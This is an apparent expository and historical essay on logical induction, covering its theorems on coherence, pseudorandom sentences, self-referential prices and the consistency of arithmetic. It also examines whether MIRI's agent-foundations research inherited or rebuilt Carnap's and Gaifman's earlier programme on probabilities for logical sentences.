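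If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the same theorem applies to "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has n or fewer symbols", since a finite search can prove each such statement. The theorem still applies if the limit of n symbols is replaced by any limit that a program can compute from n, such as 2^(2^n). A logical inductor's probability that there is no contradiction within the limit therefore tends to 1 as n grows, but its probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" does not.

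Logical inductors learn relations between sentences in a similar way. In the slow program example, the prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" on input n must add up to nearly 1 on day n, or a trader could profit by buying or selling all three together. This was the main condition of inductive coherence, and logical inductors also meet its other two conditions. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true and nobody can tell which, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3.

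### Digits of π and other unpredictable sentences

Proofs don't help with a digit of π that nobody can calculate in time. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the statements "the digit of π in place A(n) is 7", where A(n) grows far too fast for any efficient trader to keep up with. Some of these statements are true and others false, and presumably no quick method can tell which.

"Logical Induction" calls such a series pseudorandom with frequency p if, whenever an efficient method selects infinitely many of its sentences, the fraction of selected sentences that are true tends to p. The method may use the market's own prices. For a pseudorandom series, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. For the digits of π this gives 1/10.

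To see why, suppose that the price is above 0.15 on infinitely many days. A trader can sell shares on those days. These days are determined by the prices, so by pseudorandomness only about a tenth of the shares it sold will be worth 1, and it gains more than 0.05 per share on average. If the price is often below 0.05, the trader buys instead. The full proof must also limit the size of the bets, so that a run of bad luck cannot cause the trader unlimited losses.

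The result for π depends on an assumption about its digits. As Yuan notes, nobody has proved even that each digit appears a tenth of the time in the long run. If some efficient method could predict the digits better than giving each a probability of 1/10, a logical inductor would have to use it. A logical inductor does learn the pattern in the digits of 1/7, which Carnap's rule misses. The correct statements about those digits are theorems that a program can list efficiently, so their prices tend to 1.

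The frequency of true sentences doesn't always converge. Suppose sentence 1 is true if a certain remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. The next 10 sentences all depend on another such digit in the same way, the next 100 on a third, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 1/2. But if the group of 1,000 is true, at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and if the following group of 10,000 is false, at least 90 per cent of the first 11,111 are false. Judged by frequencies alone, the reasoner's probabilities look badly wrong nearly all the time.

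Garrabrant and colleagues deal with this by weakening the definition of pseudorandomness. The weaker definition considers only selections spread out enough for the result of one sentence to be known before the next ones come up. If the digits are hard to predict, the groups then count as pseudorandom and their prices tend to 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a calibration theorem. Among the sentences that a logical inductor prices at about 0.80, the fraction that are true tends to about 0.80, if it has a limit.

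In the discussion below Yuan's article, mathematicians asked whether a logical inductor could recognize analogies, which often guide their own guesses. Benson-Tilsen replied that in one sense it can. If two series of statements about different subjects are hard to decide, but their nth members are usually both true or both false, the inductor's prices for those members have to stay close together, except where some efficient method can identify the pairs that differ. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies match up statements one for one in a list that a program could quickly print. His doubt seems a fair objection to treating the theorem as an account of how mathematicians think.

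### Prices of sentences about prices

The prices of a logical inductor are computable, so sentences of arithmetic can refer to them. One such sentence is "on day n, the price of φ_n is between 0.60 and 0.70". As n grows, the price of this sentence on day n tends to 1 when it is true and to 0 when it is false, except when the price of φ_n is too close to 0.60 or 0.70 for traders to reliably determine which side it is on.

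This exception makes paradoxical sentences harmless. For each n, let χ_n be equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.80". If that price were 0.70 or less for infinitely many n, those sentences would be true, and a trader could profit by buying them and waiting for somebody to calculate the price and prove them. If it were 0.90 or more for infinitely many n, those sentences would be false, and the trader could profit by selling them. The same argument works for any fixed gap from 0.80, so the price of χ_n on day n must tend to 0.80.

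Each χ_n is either true or false, because its price is either below 0.80 or not. For large n, the price is so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can predict whether χ_n is true. The fraction of these sentences that are true repeatedly returns to near 80 per cent. If that fraction converges, its limit is therefore 80 per cent, and the price is very slightly below 0.80 about four times in five.

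Christiano and his co-authors had found a similar answer for H, the sentence about its own probability, but their answer relied on differences smaller than any ordinary fraction. In logical induction, all the prices are ordinary fractions that a program can compute, and the uncertainty comes from limited computing time.

A logical inductor also learns to take its own future prices into account. In the long run, it can't keep pricing sentences at 0.30 when its expected price for them a week later is 0.60. Roughly, its present probability for φ_n, given that its later price for φ_n will be above 0.95, is at least 0.95.

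This holds even for a sentence equivalent to "my price next week will be below 0.50". On the assumption that next week's price will be extremely close to 0.50, the sentence's probability is about 0.50. If the price is exactly 0.50, the sentence is false, so on that assumption its probability should be close to 0. The theorem allows this because it applies only to assumptions that vary continuously with the price.

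### Running time and rates of learning

The Benford algorithm and the logical induction algorithm are both far too slow to use. For sentence N, the Benford algorithm needs up to about T × N^4 × log T steps, where T is the time it allows for a single test. The logical induction algorithm has to run a growing number of traders and then search for prices by trial and error. For 20 sentences and prices in steps of 0.01, there are about 10^40 lists of prices to try, and checking one list can require calculating the combined trader's result for about a million combinations of truth values.

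Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Protecting the market only against faster traders, such as those that need at most n² steps on day n, would reduce the running time, but the prices would then not reflect patterns that take longer to detect. The algorithm also cannot be directed at a particular question that somebody needs answered.

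The criterion doesn't determine any price on any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, or change its prices on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. This is because a trader can make only a finite profit from finitely many bad days, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profits.

The algorithm's construction limits how long a mistake can last, but the limit is enormous. The combined trader never gains more than 1, and the other traders in it never lose more than 2, so a trader with budget b in place k on the list can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b). Suppose the trader that buys φ and "not φ" for 0.80 has a budget of 1 and is in place 100. It could gain up to about 7.6 × 10^30, which would take about 4 × 10^31 days at 0.20 a day. Other traders may well correct the prices much sooner, but this argument doesn't guarantee it.

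Learning ahead of proof can be slower still, because a trader can't count its profits until proofs appear. Suppose the proof of φ_n appears on day 2^n. If the trader described above buys a full share on day 10, it has to wait until day 1,024 to buy another. The proof for the second purchase arrives on day 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. Traders that spread their money over many sentences can learn faster than this, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they chose their traders to make their theorems easy to prove rather than to profit quickly.

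No improvement to the algorithm could make all its prices converge at a computable rate. If a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit, then the limits would be computable too. But the limits form a coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1, and for Peano arithmetic the program d shows that no such assignment is computable.

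## Which aims of the older programme does logical induction meet?

The price of each sentence in a logical inductor tends to a limit, and P∞ assigns each sentence its limit. Because P∞ doesn't change with time, it is the part of logical induction most like the priors of Carnap, Gaifman and Demski. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about unproved mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, that a program can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it. They then proved that ten others follow, including several that concern P∞.

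### Coherence

Limits exist because a trader could profit from a price that never settled. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60. A trader could buy one share when the price is low, sell it when the price is high, and gain at least 0.20 each time. Its risk stays limited because it never owns more than one share. (A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 might also gain every time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.)

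The limits are also coherent and give the axioms probability 1. The proof shows that any violation would let some trader profit. Suppose the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, but the limits are 0.30 for φ, 0.30 for ψ and 0.50 for "φ or ψ". Once the prices have nearly settled and the deductive process has ruled out both being true, a trader can sell φ and ψ for about 0.60 and buy "φ or ψ" for about 0.50. The shares cancel out in every plausible world, so the trader gains about 0.10 a day. Similar trades push the prices of theorems to 1 and those of refutable sentences to 0. A result from Gaifman's 1964 paper then shows that P∞ is a probability measure over the complete theories that contain the axioms.

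Demski's 2012 prior also has a coherent limit that a program can approximate. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the main appeal of their method is that its probabilities become reasonable before proofs are available.

### Keeping consistent theories open

Carnap gave every state description a positive weight. The corresponding theorem for P∞ is that P∞(φ) is above 0 unless the axioms refute φ, and below 1 unless they prove it. This makes P∞ non-dogmatic, although the probability assigned to φ on any particular day may still be 0 or 1.

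To prove the first half, suppose that the price of an unrefuted sentence φ tended to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. A million shares bought this way cost less than 1 in total, but are worth a million in any world where φ is true. Some plausible world always makes φ true, so the trader would exploit the market. The proof of the second half is similar, but uses a trader that sells instead of buying.

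A theory with infinitely many axioms, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), needs a stronger theorem. Each axiom could have positive probability while the probability that all of them are true was 0, as would happen if the axioms were independent and each had probability 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... that are jointly consistent with the base theory, then there is an ε > 0 such that P∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n. Taking φ_n to be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC shows that P∞ gives ZFC as a whole a positive probability, provided that ZFC is consistent. The trader in the proof buys its kth share when a share in some sentence on the list costs less than 1/2^k. Some world makes the whole list true, and in that world all the trader's shares pay off.

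The theorem cannot cover theories that no program can list, as Garrabrant's 2015 halving argument shows. Applied to P∞, the argument produces an infinite list of implications that is consistent with a sentence s, although the probability that s and the first n implications are all true tends to 0. No program can therefore produce this list. Discussing the 2015 result, Benya Fallenstein suggested that such a theory might be impossible to list only because no program can compute the probabilities used to choose its sentences.

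A logical inductor can also take in new axioms by conditioning. Its conditional prices are the usual ratios, capped at 1 because early prices for "φ and ψ" can exceed those for ψ. If the two prices are 0.12 and 0.01, for example, the uncapped ratio is 12. The conditional prices still form a logical inductor for the axioms with ψ added. This remains true if the reasoner conditions on one more sentence each day from an efficiently computable list. A troll who supplies such a list therefore can't drive the probability of φ to 0 unless the list and the axioms together refute φ.

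*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* argues that giving positive probability to an infinite list of sentences has a drawback. A reasoner that trusts a program can't know in advance whether the program will ever print φ, so it can't say by when its estimate for φ will be accurate. Appel suggests that the reasoner could instead raise its probability for each sentence when the trusted program prints it, without having given the infinite list positive probability beforehand.

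### Learning patterns in observations

To compare P∞ with Solomonoff's universal semimeasure M, add new symbols b_1, b_2, b_3, ... to the language, one for each observation, which the axioms do not mention. Each finite sequence of bits σ then corresponds to a sentence stating which of the first symbols are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ dominates M, which means that for some constant C above 0,

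P∞(σ) > C × M(σ) for every σ.

If C were 1/1000, P∞ would give every sequence of observations, however long, more than a thousandth of the probability that M gives it. So P∞ learns every computable sequence, as M does.

A related theorem about single sentences shows how a trader can enforce such a bound. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. Then there is a constant C above 0 such that P∞(φ) is at least C/2^κ(φ) for every sentence φ that the axioms do not refute. For each k, a trader can buy one share of every sentence φ that costs less than 1/2^(k+κ(φ)). The numbers 1/2^κ(φ) add up to at most 1, so these purchases cost at most 1/2^k for each k and at most 1 in total. If no constant C worked, then for every k there would be an unrefuted sentence so cheap that the trader would buy k shares of it. That sentence is true in some world,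 so the trader's possible gains would have no limit. A similar trader can compare the prices of bit sequences with M, as long as it avoids paying twice for overlapping sequences.

M does not dominate P∞. Suppose that the nth bit records whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. A program can list the conditions that the bits must satisfy to describe a complete, consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic, so P∞ gives these conditions a positive probability. M gives them probability 0, because otherwise a program that tosses coins would have a positive chance of printing such a theory, which is known to be impossible. As more axioms of arithmetic are added each day, the probability M gives to the axioms so far tends to 0, so conditioning M on them is not a safe way to get coherent beliefs. The same impossibility result shows that no computable prior can give all of Peano arithmetic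 a positive probability, which supports Appel's point about cost.

Dominance is incompatible with Carnap's symmetry between individuals. A symmetrical prior must give the same probability to all 184,756 arrangements of ten trues and ten falses, so a sequence of twenty observations that alternates between true and false gets at most 1/184,756. This bound tends to 0 as the number of observations grows. P∞ gives endless alternation a positive probability, so it cannot be symmetrical. The lack of symmetry seems to be an advantage in mathematics, where a number's position often matters.

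P∞ is only computably approximable, so Putnam's construction still produces a pattern that P∞ fails to learn. A market that announced P∞, the end point of the learning process, every day from the start would not satisfy the logical induction criterion. Roughly, a trader could use the prices to work out Putnam's pattern and then bet on it at longer and longer odds. The criterion is a standard for a process of learning, whereas the older programme looked for an ideal prior.

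### Is arithmetic consistent?

Gaifman inductivity is the property that P∞ clearly lacks. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm cannot have it. This follows from the non-dogmatism theorem, which implies that a true Π1 sentence the axioms do not prove must have a limiting probability below 1.

Let Con be the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and assume that it is true. It is a Π1 sentence because it has the form "for every number n, no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols". The inductor comes to assign high probability to the instances of Con before they are proved. But Peano arithmetic can neither prove Con, as Gödel showed, nor refute it, so P∞(Con) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

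Suppose P∞(Con) is 0.7, whereas the Gaifman condition would require 1. The remaining 0.3 belongs to theories whose models have extra numbers that no numeral names. These models contain a "proof" of a contradiction, but its length is one of the extra numbers.

If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent tends to 1, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then. A program that assumed every theory to be consistent until someone refuted it would also accept all the instances, but it would wrongly treat these theories as consistent. If a program never stops and the axioms cannot prove this, the inductor's probability that it never stops does not tend to 1. However, the inductor's probability that the program will run for longer than any given computable limit tends to 1.

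Empirical laws behave the same way. Let F be a new predicate. A program can list the sentences F(0), F(1), F(2), … together with "something is not F", and these sentences are consistent together. P∞ therefore gives them positive joint probability, so the law "everything is F" does not reach probability 1 even after conditioning on every named instance. The probability that the next number is F, given that all earlier ones are, does tend to 1, which is enough for Carnap's engineer.

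It is not enough for someone who wants to know whether arithmetic is consistent. Their question is about proofs that a person could in principle write down, and every such proof has a length that some numeral names, so there can be no unnamed exception. Adding Con to the axioms raises its probability to 1, but the enlarged theory has its own consistency sentence, to which the inductor will again assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

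The inductor's doubt can be defended, because its only information is the theorems that the deductive process prints, and none of them rules out extra numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the doubt is useful. The theorem on conditioning allows any sentence consistent with the axioms, including "not Con", so "not Con" must keep some probability. In the discussion of Garrabrant's 2015 result, Charlie Steiner said that requiring certainty only about provable sentences is basically the opposite of the Gaifman condition, and that people's intuitions about good logical probabilities evidently conflict.

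Which intuition is right seems to depend on the question. The doubt is correct for a reasoner investigating what the axioms leave open, but a mistake for one asking about the ordinary numbers. Like the market, every method that a program can approximate, that is coherent in the limit and that is certain of the axioms makes this kind of mistake about some true Π1 sentence. The doubt doesn't affect bets that a finite computation can settle.

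### Does logic determine a single value?

Carnap had hoped that logic alone would settle degrees of confirmation, and in one respect logical induction comes closer to this than he did. If the remote digits of π are pseudorandom, the probability that every logical inductor assigns on day n to "the digit in place A(n) is 7" tends to 1/10, without anyone having to choose a value for a parameter like Carnap's λ. All logical inductors also agree in the limit on every sentence that the axioms prove or refute.

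Two logical inductors for the same axioms can disagree about the sentences that the axioms leave open. We can prove this with the theorem about infinite lists, by which P∞ gives "b_1, b_2, b_3 and all the rest are true" some positive probability ε. We choose k so that 1/2^k is below ε. The first k symbols have 2^k possible patterns of true and false, whose probabilities add up to 1, so at least one pattern has a probability of 1/2^k or less. We then swap each symbol that this pattern makes false with its negation throughout the market. The result is another logical inductor for the same axioms, because we could translate any trader that exploited it into one that exploits the original. The original gives "the first k symbols are all true" a probability of at least ε, while the new one gives it at most 1/2^k, which is less than ε.

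The traders' weights help determine the algorithm's values. In the earlier example, trader A bought shares of φ below 0.90, trader B bought them below 0.30, and their weights of 1/2 and 1/4 led to a price of 0.70. Swapping the weights lowers the price to 0.50. If φ is never settled, no payout will show which trader was right. The order of the proofs can also affect the values, because it determines which worlds are still plausible each day and therefore how far the algorithm cuts each trader's orders to keep the trader within budget. By contrast, the limit of Eisenstat's prior depends only on the set of theorems eventually announced.

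The bound C/2^κ(φ) still leaves many probability assignments possible. It holds whichever universal computer we use to measure κ, but the constant C changes with that choice, and the theorem gives no value for C. For any single undecided sentence, the bound therefore rules out only 0 and 1. In logical induction, the probabilities depend on the list of traders and their weights, much as Carnap's depended on λ and the choice of predicates.

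### Limits without deadlines

Mercier and colleagues' complaint about unknown rates of convergence applies to P∞ too. They also prove that no coherent prior that gives probability 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic can be approximated only from below or only from above. P∞ is such a prior, so no general method can turn its successive prices into lower bounds that rise to the limit or upper bounds that fall to it.

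Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, even for theorems, no program can compute a deadline by which a logical inductor's probabilities will be close to their limits. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's probability stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test any sentence by searching at the same time for a proof and for a probability that is outside some margin after the deadline for that margin. If the sentence is not a theorem, its probability converges to a limit below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. We could therefore write a program that decides which sentences are theorems, and no such program exists.

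Mercier and colleagues leave open how a computable function could learn logic. One of their suggestions is to require only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" can conclude B. A logical inductor meets this requirement in the long run, and the probabilities it assigns each day are computable. The theorems about learning ahead of proof also establish more than that these probabilities are eventually right. But they don't specify how large n has to be, so the complaint about rates still applies.

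Garrabrant and colleagues answer the objection that their algorithm is impractical by comparing it with Solomonoff's theory. That theory is uncomputable, but its basic idea, to consult many predictors and reward the accurate ones, is common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will supply a similar idea for reasoning about logic. This is a fair defence, but it makes the value of logical induction depend on methods that other people would have to find.

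"Logical Induction" describes its results on two other aims as interesting but unclear. One is to answer questions about impossible situations. For example, mathematicians can sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a kind now known not to exist. A logical inductor has conditional prices for such questions, but once the deductive process has refuted the assumption, no plausible world makes it true. Traders then can't profit from bad answers, so the logical induction criterion no longer restricts the answers.

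The other aim is to use old evidence. A logical inductor can assign an intermediate probability to the claim that a theory entails a known fact, so finding the proof can change the theory's probability, as Garber wanted. The criterion doesn't guarantee that the probability will rise in any particular case. In the algorithm, trader number k starts trading on day k and earns nothing for earlier facts that it would have predicted. A trader could test its theory against those facts before betting, but passing the test wouldn't increase its starting budget.

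### Extensions to decisions and language models

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) discusses logical induction alongside the Boundedly Rational Inductive Agent, which makes decisions through a market where the highest-bidding trader wins the right to handle a decision problem. The paper describes the main result about each method as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim in economics that nobody can consistently beat the market.

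*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a betting test to language models. It takes a finite set of statements with known logical relations and treats the model's probability of answering "yes" to each one as a price. It then measures incoherence as the largest profit a trader can guarantee by buying and selling at most one share in total. For example, if a model gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.6, a trader can sell half a share of each, receive 0.6 and pay out 0.5, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1. The model must also give the same answer when someone rephrases or translates the question. Restricting the measure to limited classes of traders gives weaker tests.

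This test gives a number for a particular model at a particular time, whereas the logical induction criterion concerns behaviour in the limit. But the test covers only a finite set of statements whose logical relations somebody has already worked out, and a model can pass it with coherent probabilities that are badly wrong.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, presents logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. In the survey, the problem arises from programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove a certain statement about it within a fixed budget. Such a program treats a statement it has nearly proved the same as one it has no reason to believe. Assigning probabilities to unproved statements would let it distinguish the two.

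## Did agent foundations inherit the programme or rebuild it?

Logical induction has several properties that Carnap or Gaifman asked for decades earlier. Alignment researchers may have got the ideas from their work, or they may have developed the ideas independently and found the older papers later. They may also have been solving a different problem that needs some of the same mathematics.

The case for inheritance rests mainly on what Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in *Logical Induction* (2016). They say that Gaifman developed the notion of coherence they use, and one of their proofs needs a theorem from his 1964 paper. They trace non-dogmatism to section 53 of Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability*, and they credit Gaifman with the property known as "Gaifman inductivity".

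Judging by the earlier documents, agent foundations more likely rebuilt the programme than inherited it. Demski defined coherent probabilities in 2012 without citing any work from the 1940s to the 1960s. In 2013, people at MIRI had a theorem about learning universal laws but did not yet know whether Gaifman had already published it.

One reason to think agent foundations took up a different problem is that its reasoner is uncertain about different things. Carnap and Gaifman imagined someone who knows all of logic and is unsure about the world, while Garrabrant and colleagues imagined someone who is unsure about logic and whose beliefs change as proofs arrive. Both approaches use the same rules for "and", "or" and "not", but this may be little evidence of inheritance, since anyone who attaches numbers to claims needs such rules.

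On this view the real ancestors are people like I. J. Good and the mathematician George Pólya, who studied how mathematicians judge conjectures. In the discussion below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield credits Pólya with treating the plausibility of mathematics as degrees of belief, and he gives an example. Someone is 50 per cent sure of a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that if the height is set to 0, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. A correct formula has to pass this test. If the probability that the formula is wrong but passes anyway is 0.1, the probability that it is right rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. The calculation uses nothing that Gaifman proved about quantifiers. (Corfield recalls that in 2003 there was a good deal of scepticism about applying Bayesian ideas to mathematics at all.)

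Citations alone aren't enough to decide between these accounts. A citation shows that an author acknowledges a work, but not that the author got an idea from it. People add references after finishing a proof, and they leave them out for lack of space or time.

Dated drafts, the authors' recollections and shared oddities are better evidence of whether agent foundations inherited the programme. Editors of ancient texts infer that one scribe copied another when both make the same mistakes, and a shared unusual choice of axioms or peculiar name can likewise suggest inheritance. If the later problem was different from Gaifman's, he should have been unable to state it in his own terms.

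### Seven references

Demski wrote *Logical Prior Probability* at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, with funding from the US Army and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. He gives several reasons for wanting a prior over theories, such as studying realistic reasoning, but none concerns AI safety. So the framework that Garrabrant and colleagues say they use came from outside MIRI, and Demski brought it with him when he began working with MIRI.

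The paper has seven references. Two are textbooks, one on logic and one on algorithmic information theory, the field that grew out of Solomonoff's work. Two concern programs that invent mathematical conjectures, and one concerns a generalized measure of complexity. The other two are Gaifman's 2004 paper on limited reasoners and Brian Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003). The paper does not cite Gaifman's 1964 paper, Scott and Krauss, or Carnap.

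Demski says that he follows Weatherson in setting out what it means for probabilities to respect a logic. Weatherson wanted probability laws that would also work for other logics, including intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not a general law. Demski simplifies them for ordinary logic:

- P(A) = 0 if A is refutable.
- P(A) = 1 if A is provable.
- If A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B).
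- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

An assignment satisfies these rules exactly when it is coherent. By the third rule, equivalent sentences have the same probability. To derive P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), let A be "φ and ψ" and B be "φ and not ψ". Then "A or B" is equivalent to φ, and "A and B" is a contradiction with probability 0, so the equation follows from the last rule.

Demski probably didn't take coherence from Gaifman, at least not directly, because a reader of Gaifman's 1964 paper would not have needed a paper on intuitionistic logic for it. Weatherson was adapting the standard laws of probability, which are no longer attributed to anyone in particular.

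Demski had read Gaifman's later paper, since he quotes its example of Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Mathematicians showed in 1903 that it is not, so this belief, together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primes, implied that 0 = 1. Demski uses the example to introduce logical omniscience, and he describes Gaifman's proposal to require consistency only within a finite set of sentences. He doesn't use that proposal to build his prior. The prior comes from the other textbook, since he describes it as similar to the priors of algorithmic probability.

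Others in the same circle also read the 2004 paper. One of them, in an online list of work on logical uncertainty, praised its elegance but complained that Gaifman never worked an example through to the end.

### Was Sawin's theorem already in Gaifman and Snir?

After a MIRI workshop in 2013, somebody asked in an online discussion whether a result by Will Sawin was a special case of Theorem 3.7 in Gaifman and Snir's paper. As the questioner put it, Sawin had proved that any coherent, computably approximable probability that gives true Π1 sentences probability 1 must give some true Π2 sentence probability 0. Alex Mennen had looked at the older paper and thought "probably not". Another contributor, who was still working through its earlier sections, agreed but would not have been surprised to find another relevant theorem in the paper.

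The reason given in the reply was that Sawin's theorem is about probabilities that a program can approximate, while Gaifman and Snir consider only probabilities that assign 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can approximate them.

This answer seems right, because the two classes of probabilities have no members in common, so a theorem about one can't be a special case of a theorem about the other. Sawin's conclusion is false for Gaifman and Snir's probabilities, which give every true Π2 sentence probability 1.

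But the writer went too far in adding that it would be fairly surprising if the paper contained anything relevant. Gaifman and Snir already knew that certainty about arithmetic makes a probability undefinable, which is half of the 2026 proof by which Mercier and his co-authors ruled out computably approximable priors with the Gaifman condition. Their result is closely related to Sawin's theorem, though not identical to it.

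The exchange is good evidence that the participants had their theorem first and looked for precedents afterwards. The people looking had not yet finished reading the older paper. This suggests that they rebuilt at least this result rather than inheriting it. The exchange also shows that they knew about Gaifman and Snir by 2013, well before MIRI released Sawin and Demski's report in December 2014.

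Sawin's method is weak evidence on whether agent foundations inherited the programme or rebuilt it. He used a sentence that refers to the reasoner's own probabilities, which resembles Putnam's contrary sequence of 1963, but logicians learn this technique from Gödel and Turing, so he need not have taken it from Putnam.

### Christiano's axioms and Hahn's finite stock

According to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), Paul Christiano devised the approach to reflective probabilities, and it was developed further at a series of workshops. One participant recalled that he arrived at a week-long workshop with the idea of using a fixed-point theorem. When MIRI announced the draft in March 2013, it called the result "(what seems to be) the first definition of truth" expressive enough for reflective reasoning. The words "what seems to be" suggest that MIRI thought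 the result was new but had not ruled out a predecessor.

The draft's list of axioms also left out the rule about equivalent sentences. Somebody copying a definition from Gaifman, who worked with measures on sentences, would probably have copied that rule too. The omission suggests that people wrote down from memory what a probability on sentences should satisfy, though it could simply be a slip.

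The draft's central axiom was P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), whereas Demski took a rule about "or" from Weatherson. The draft's axiom appears again in Hahn's note on the December 2013 workshop, which Christiano attended, and in Yuan's 2016 article. Coherence therefore seems to have entered agent foundations at least twice, in two different forms, and people at the workshops used the draft's form rather than Demski's. This evidence is only suggestive, because the axiom is a natural one to write down.

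Hahn's note describes a mathematician with finite memory who keeps only a set S of sentences in mind. The mathematician must give two equivalent sentences the same probability only if some proof of their equivalence consists entirely of sentences from S. Gaifman had proposed the same restriction in 2004.

Hahn doesn't mention Gaifman. The section on past work names only Demski and Marcus Hutter, each followed by the placeholder "[REF]". The note comes from a collection that people wrote quickly during or right after the workshop, so the omission means very little.

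Hahn could easily have got the idea from Demski's 2012 paper, however, which summarizes Gaifman's proposal in one sentence. Hahn discusses Demski's prior in detail and adapts it to a finite S, and anyone who had read all ten pages of Demski's paper would have seen the idea. It therefore seems more likely than not that Hahn borrowed it, either from the paper or from somebody at the workshop who knew it. But a mathematician thinking about finite memory could also have arrived at the restriction quickly without borrowing it, and Hahn gives finite memory as the reason for it.

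### The credits grow

By 2015 MIRI was paying more attention to the history. According to MIRI's summary, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein discussed a number of historical results in *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, published that January. In an online discussion of one of MIRI's overview papers, a defender of the paper wrote that MIRI had by no means started the field. The defender traced it from Bernoulli and Boole through Łoś and Gaifman to Joseph Halpern and Hutter, but did not list Carnap.

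In *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, Eisenstat (2015) recommended that newcomers read Soares and Fallenstein's overview and, if they wanted to learn some logic, four chapters of *Computability and Logic* by George Boolos and others. Demski cites the same textbook, and Carnap's student Richard Jeffrey co-wrote it, but the recommended chapters cover infinite sets and basic logic, not inductive logic.

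Eisenstat wanted the workshop to ask which priors have which properties, and the overview lists eight such properties. Paris and Vencovská work in much the same way in pure inductive logic, and their book came out in the same year. Nothing in the note suggests that anyone at the workshop knew of that field, where researchers had been proving theorems for decades about which conditions are compatible.

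In their paper on the Benford test, Garrabrant and colleagues give a brief history of probability and logic. They begin with Richard Cox, who argued that probability theory is the only acceptable generalization of Boolean logic. They then move from measures on Boolean algebras to Łoś, Gaifman's 1964 paper, Nilsson, Theodore Hailperin and Hutter. Their 25 references don't include Carnap, Scott and Krauss, or Putnam.

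They add that most of this work does not address computability. That is fair to Łoś and to Gaifman in 1964, who were not trying to say what a program could do. It is less fair to Nilsson, who worried about how much computation his method required. The more serious omission is Putnam, who had made computability a central demand in his dispute with Carnap. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues also leave him out when they trace the demand for a computable method to Good, Hacking and Eells.

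The Benford paper is technically closer to research on learning from expert advice, which it cites. In that research, a program combines many forecasters and is meant to do almost as well as the best of them. One of the cited works concerns predictions whose results arrive late, as the results of long computations do.

Experts from outside MIRI commented on two of the papers from this period. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, compiled their comments in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* knew of nobody doing research on "anything quite like this" and wanted a comparison with E. Mark Gold's 1960s work on learning a language in the limit. A second reviewer described the definition as a variant of ones others had proposed, and would have liked some mention of proof complexity, the study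 of how long proofs have to be. Neither reviewer mentioned Carnap or Gaifman.

The reviewers disagreed more openly about a companion paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor on learning when feedback can be delayed without limit. One listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback, some of which the paper cited, and wrote that the existing framework would have been sufficient, so Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had no need to introduce it again in unclear notation. The other thought the setup was so new that it had no prior work to draw on. The first reviewer's complaint is direct testimony that MIRI's researchers sometimes rebuilt what they could have borrowed, although it concerns machine learning rather than logic. The disagreement also shows that a reviewer's claim that something is new deserves little weight, since Open Philanthropy's reviewers each knew their own area.

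*Logical Induction* gives by far the fullest history. Garrabrant and colleagues date the idea of learning from statistical patterns to Savage in 1967, self-knowledge to Hintikka in 1962, and a form of self-trust to Hilbert in 1902. They know of no one before Demski who formally stated the idea of giving positive probability to a whole infinite theory that a program can list. They apologize that the full history is too long and rich to do justice to.

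They are more specific about inspiration, which is closer to what a historian wants. They name three main sources and one further influence:

- Dutch book arguments were "a key inspiration" for the logical induction criterion.
- Solomonoff's theory was a significant inspiration for the algorithm, which they regard as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty.
- Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had used prediction markets in 2012 to design a learning method, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that one can see their own results as an extension of that idea to every sentence of a formal language.
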